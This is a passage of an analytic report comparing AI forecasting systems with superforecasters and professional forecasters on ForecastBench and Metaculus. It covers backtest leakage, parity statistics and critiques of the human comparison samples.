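In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that the AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, although superforecasters still led the live leaderboard. The two results are compatible because the AIA result came from a backtest, which the team ran itself on past questions.

A backtest lets a new system answer the same questions that superforecasters answered, which avoids the leaderboard's statistical extrapolation between different question sets. Developers can also rerun it after every change.

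The main danger in a backtest is temporal leakage. Murphy's audit flagged few leaks in BLF's search results, but they appeared in results for 14 of the 76 October questions for which BLF searched the web. A model's training data may also include facts from after its developer's stated cutoff, and a data series downloaded today may contain revised figures that nobody had at the time. Precautions against leakage can also make a backtest too hard. Murphy's filter removed 577 search results that a second model classified as clean, about 30% of all the clean results.

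Backtests also let developers choose a design after seeing how it scores. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team that keeps testing against the same benchmark can overfit it, making changes that suit those questions but not forecasting in general. It reports that rankings from its past questions track live rankings, but treats live tournaments as the final test.

Live entrants also have to submit their forecasts on time. One of the DeepForecaster team's comparison models has no ForecastBench score because it missed a submission. Murphy's results for BLF did not depend on meeting a deadline, and he says they do not establish how the system would perform live. The AIA team tested its system live on prediction markets and found it competitive with the market consensus, but the sample was modest. In the team's larger backtest of 1,610 market questions, the system was slightly less accurate than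 the market, though combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone.

### What the rankings reveal about the methods

All the systems with published methods search for current information. xAI, Cassi, BLF and the AIA Forecaster combine several forecasts, and Cassi, Grok 4.20, Foresight-32B and BLF use the market price on market questions. But the leaderboard can't show which of these features matters most, since entries usually differ in model, tools and submission date at once.

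The standings of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, illustrate the problem. Cassi had an overall index of 67.9. Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview both had 67.8, although FRI had given Gemini only the question and the freeze value, with no search or other tools. GPT-5 had 67.2 under the same conditions, only 0.7 points below a Cassi system that used GPT-5 as one of its forecasters. That gap does not measure the value of Cassi's searches and extra stages, because the entries answered different questions and their confidence intervals overlap. Cassi's two entries with and without crowd adjustment are a much better comparison, since they apparently differed only in that step.

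Metaculus tested search setups separately in its spring 2026 tournament by running eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different setups. It found no differences beyond what chance could explain. This suggests that the choice of search provider matters little, at least for that model, but it doesn't show that search itself is unimportant.

After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. The survey is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because developers who build better scaffolds may also be better at other things. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

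## How the entrants compare with superforecasters and the public

Every comparison between AI systems and people on the leaderboard uses human forecasts from a survey that FRI ran in July 2024. Those forecasts have not been updated since, although AI systems have entered new ones every two weeks.

### The July 2024 survey

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters. They also recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. They took 200 questions from the set they had given to the LLMs. Each member of the public answered 20 of these in a one-hour survey. The superforecasters also started with 20 questions each but had nine days. They worked alone for roughly the first half, then could read each other's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and answer extra ones.

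Questions received an average of 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters, though some received only three from superforecasters. Each superforecaster therefore answered about 41 questions on average, twice the number they started with.

FRI scores only the median forecast of each group. If five superforecasters answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the group's forecast is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the last person had answered 50%.

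By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions had resolved, and the 110 dataset questions had produced 521 outcomes. The next dataset outcomes come in July 2027, three years after the survey, so the superforecasters' dataset score will barely change before then.

The survey also provided FRI's only direct comparison of people and LLMs, because the people and 17 LLMs answered the same questions. In the first results, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096, the public had 0.121 and the best LLM, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over both was statistically significant. Claude did better than the public on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153) and worse on market questions (0.107 against 0.089). Some market scores were provisional, because FRI scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the platform's current probability.

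### The standings from October 2025 to April 2026

When FRI relaunched the benchmark in October 2025, superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5 was the best LLM with 0.101. Bastani and colleagues compared both with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement on that score, and GPT-4.5 60%.

The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. FRI runs some models with more than one prompt, so fewer than 20 different models may have overtaken it. Even so, several LLMs without web search were now more accurate than the median forecast of a crowd of non-experts.

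Outside teams reached the top of the AI rankings in January 2026. xAI's preview of Grok 4.20 and Cassi's system tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters and ahead of FRI's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In March they were still tied, with 0.103 against the superforecasters' 0.086. Adjusted scores shift as more questions resolve, so both scores are worse than those of the October leaders even though the superforecasters' forecasts had not changed. The gap between the superforecasters and the top AI systems is more informative than the scores themselves, and it narrowed only from 0.020 to 0.017 in five months.

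Kučinskas and colleagues reported scores of 70.6 for the superforecasters and 67.9 for the two AI systems on the Brier Index, which FRI adopted in March. The best LLM's score had risen by 2.4 points in the previous year, so at that rate the 2.7-point gap was equivalent to a little over a year of progress. By 20 April the gap had widened to 3.0 points.

### When FRI expected parity

FRI has repeatedly estimated when LLMs would match superforecasters. In the original paper, Karger and colleagues expressed the estimate in terms of model size and quality rather than a date. They projected that an LLM would match superforecasters when its training took about 6.5 × 10²⁶ computing operations, but the 95% confidence interval covered nearly a thousandfold range. From October 2025, FRI fitted a straight line to the best LLM scores over time and extended it to estimate when LLMs would reach the superforecasters'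 score.

| Projection published | Overall parity | 95% interval | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026, using Brier scores | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 | | |
| March 2026, using the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 | | |

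In October, FRI expected systems to match the superforecasters overall later than on either type of question alone. This is probably because o3 led on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, while matching the superforecasters overall requires one system to be good at both.

The two March dates differ because a trend that is straight in Brier scores is curved in the Brier Index. Kučinskas and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the line to only a few models from about two years, and that the intervals do not account for progress speeding up or slowing down.

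Respondents to FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public about the future of AI, expected a longer wait. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those who gave early dates thought the achievement would mean little. One respondent argued that with so many systems entering, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

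According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Dominus found that an AI system first passed them on market questions on 29 June. Both events came slightly before the dates FRI had projected in January. Overall parity is harder to compare with the projections because FRI had projected when the scores would be equal, but its July announcement used a weaker standard.

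### The July 2026 parity finding

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecaster median. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's best entry, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

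A p-value of 0.15 means that if the two forecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the direction tested, about 15% of the time. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. The superforecasters apparently still had the best overall score, since *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces an FRI table with them in the top row.

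Failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. With few enough questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable. To show that two forecasters are effectively equal, FRI would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore and show that the true difference is very probably smaller. Its July post reports no such test.

In Dominus's August figures for market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. The 95% intervals ran from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Cassi could be anywhere from about 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. A difference as large as the superforecasters' overall lead in January, which was 0.017, could therefore go unnoticed.

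Among the AI systems that FRI names, Cassi was the first to lead the superforecasters on market questions, although an anonymous entry was also ahead of them in July. Dominus calls the entry Cassi-2026-05-10, which suggests that it first submitted forecasts in the round of 10 May. The 50-day wait would then have ended on 29 June, the day an AI first passed the superforecasters. If so, Cassi's August score covers only questions that resolved within about three months, while the superforecasters' questions had up to two years to resolve. FRI's adjustment for difficulty accounts for some of this difference, but Cassi's record on questions that take longer to resolve is still unknown.

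FRI made a stronger claim about dataset questions, saying that many AI systems probably outperform superforecasters on them. Seventeen entries were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard, up from one shortly before. FRI expected many of them to stay ahead on dataset questions once they reached the tournament leaderboard.

Seventeen entries are harder to dismiss as luck than the four that Good Judgment discussed in April, three of which soon fell back. But the 17 results are not independent, because some come from the same team and all are compared with the same superforecaster score. An error in that score would affect every comparison.

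### Good Judgment's objections and FRI's caveats

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected on 24 July that FRI was comparing constantly improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating".

FRI had already acknowledged the age of the sample in July. It cautioned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results could change as more questions resolve. It also said that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the evidence is more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

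An old sample could also understate what superforecasters can do now, since they might forecast better with 2026 AI tools than they did in 2024. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says top human forecasters already use AI for research and to supplement their own analysis.

The superforecasters could share forecasts and talk to each other in the second half of the survey, so the complaint about working alone is only partly right. But this was much less collaboration than in Good Judgment's usual process. Good Judgment says that even its basic projects typically involve at least 16 superforecasters per question, plus people assigned to challenge the forecasts. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind superforecasting, in which teams consistently beat individuals.

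Good Judgment's clients also get updated forecasts as news arrives, but on ForecastBench neither people nor AI systems can revise a forecast after the deadline. This rule doesn't obviously favour AI, but it means that the benchmark doesn't measure who would be better at following a question for months.

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that its clients ask a different kind of question, about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which there is little data. It contrasts these with two market questions from FRI's July post that sports or climate records could help to answer: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This difference limits what parity on ForecastBench means for a client, but it is not evidence that superforecasters are still ahead on ForecastBench's own questions. Good Judgment says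 LLMs have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it describes the sample as small.

### One system against the median of a crowd

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of Bastani and colleagues' October 2025 post objected that the leaderboard puts LLMs at a disadvantage because it compares a single LLM with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The reader suggested comparing one LLM with one superforecaster, or a crowd of LLMs with a crowd of superforecasters.

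This is a strong objection to comparisons with a plain LLM such as GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 was 0.020 behind the group, it may have been level with, or ahead of, many of the individuals in it. The objection is weaker for the best outside entries because they also combine several forecasts. xAI averaged eight forecasts in autumn 2025, about as many as the superforecasters gave for a typical question, and Cassi combined forecasts from different models. But repeated runs of one model probably share more errors than different people do, so averaging eight runs helps less than averaging eight independent forecasters.

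### The new superforecaster round and the latest standings

FRI planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026 and to update the dataset questions. It also planned to add quantile questions, which ask for a range of possible values instead of the probability that the answer is yes. These would partly address Good Judgment's complaint that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions.

FRI had apparently published no results from the new round by early December 2026, and whether the survey has taken place is unconfirmed. Alexander spoke to FRI staff for an article published on 19 November. He wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, but he still relied on the July announcement for ForecastBench.

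A new survey would let FRI compare people and current AI systems on the same questions without extrapolating. The dataset results would start to arrive within weeks, but the market results could take much longer, as they have for the 2024 survey. Good Judgment expects the new survey to solve little if FRI keeps the old design, because the human forecasts would immediately start to become outdated again.

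The most recent dated standings, from Dominus, cover market questions on 11 August 2026. Cassi scored 76.6 on the Brier Index, ahead of the superforecasters at 75.6. The order may have changed since.

### Comparisons with newer human forecasts

Metaculus has its bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season, so its comparison does not rely on an old human sample. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935).

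The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
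| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

Metaculus published the intervals up to spring 2026, and the one for summer is a rough calculation from Wilson's p-value. Either team could still be several points better, so this result, like FRI's, does not prove that they are equal. But the 2026 intervals exclude gaps as large as those of early 2025, which is good evidence that the bots have largely caught up on these questions. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as showing that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin", a claim that was already out of date for spring 2026.

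When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best bots.

These results compare AI systems with Metaculus's professionals rather than the superforecasters FRI surveyed for ForecastBench, and only on questions that resolve within a short period. AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the site's ordinary users. They held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 contest when de Neufville wrote about it in August, with Cassi fourth and Mantic fifth. He considers the contest more of an exhibition than a rigorous comparison.

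A test by the Financial Times was less favourable to AI. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market but no better. According to its explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. The Financial Times concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

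Good Judgment says that superforecasters, in contrast, have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its *Alternative data* summarises an earlier Financial Times article that found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI at one point put it below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one such meeting is weak evidence of better judgement.

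The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen. It was also a backtest, though with controls to keep out later information. The result gives reason to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters on every kind of question, but it is much too narrow to overturn the findings from ForecastBench or Metaculus.
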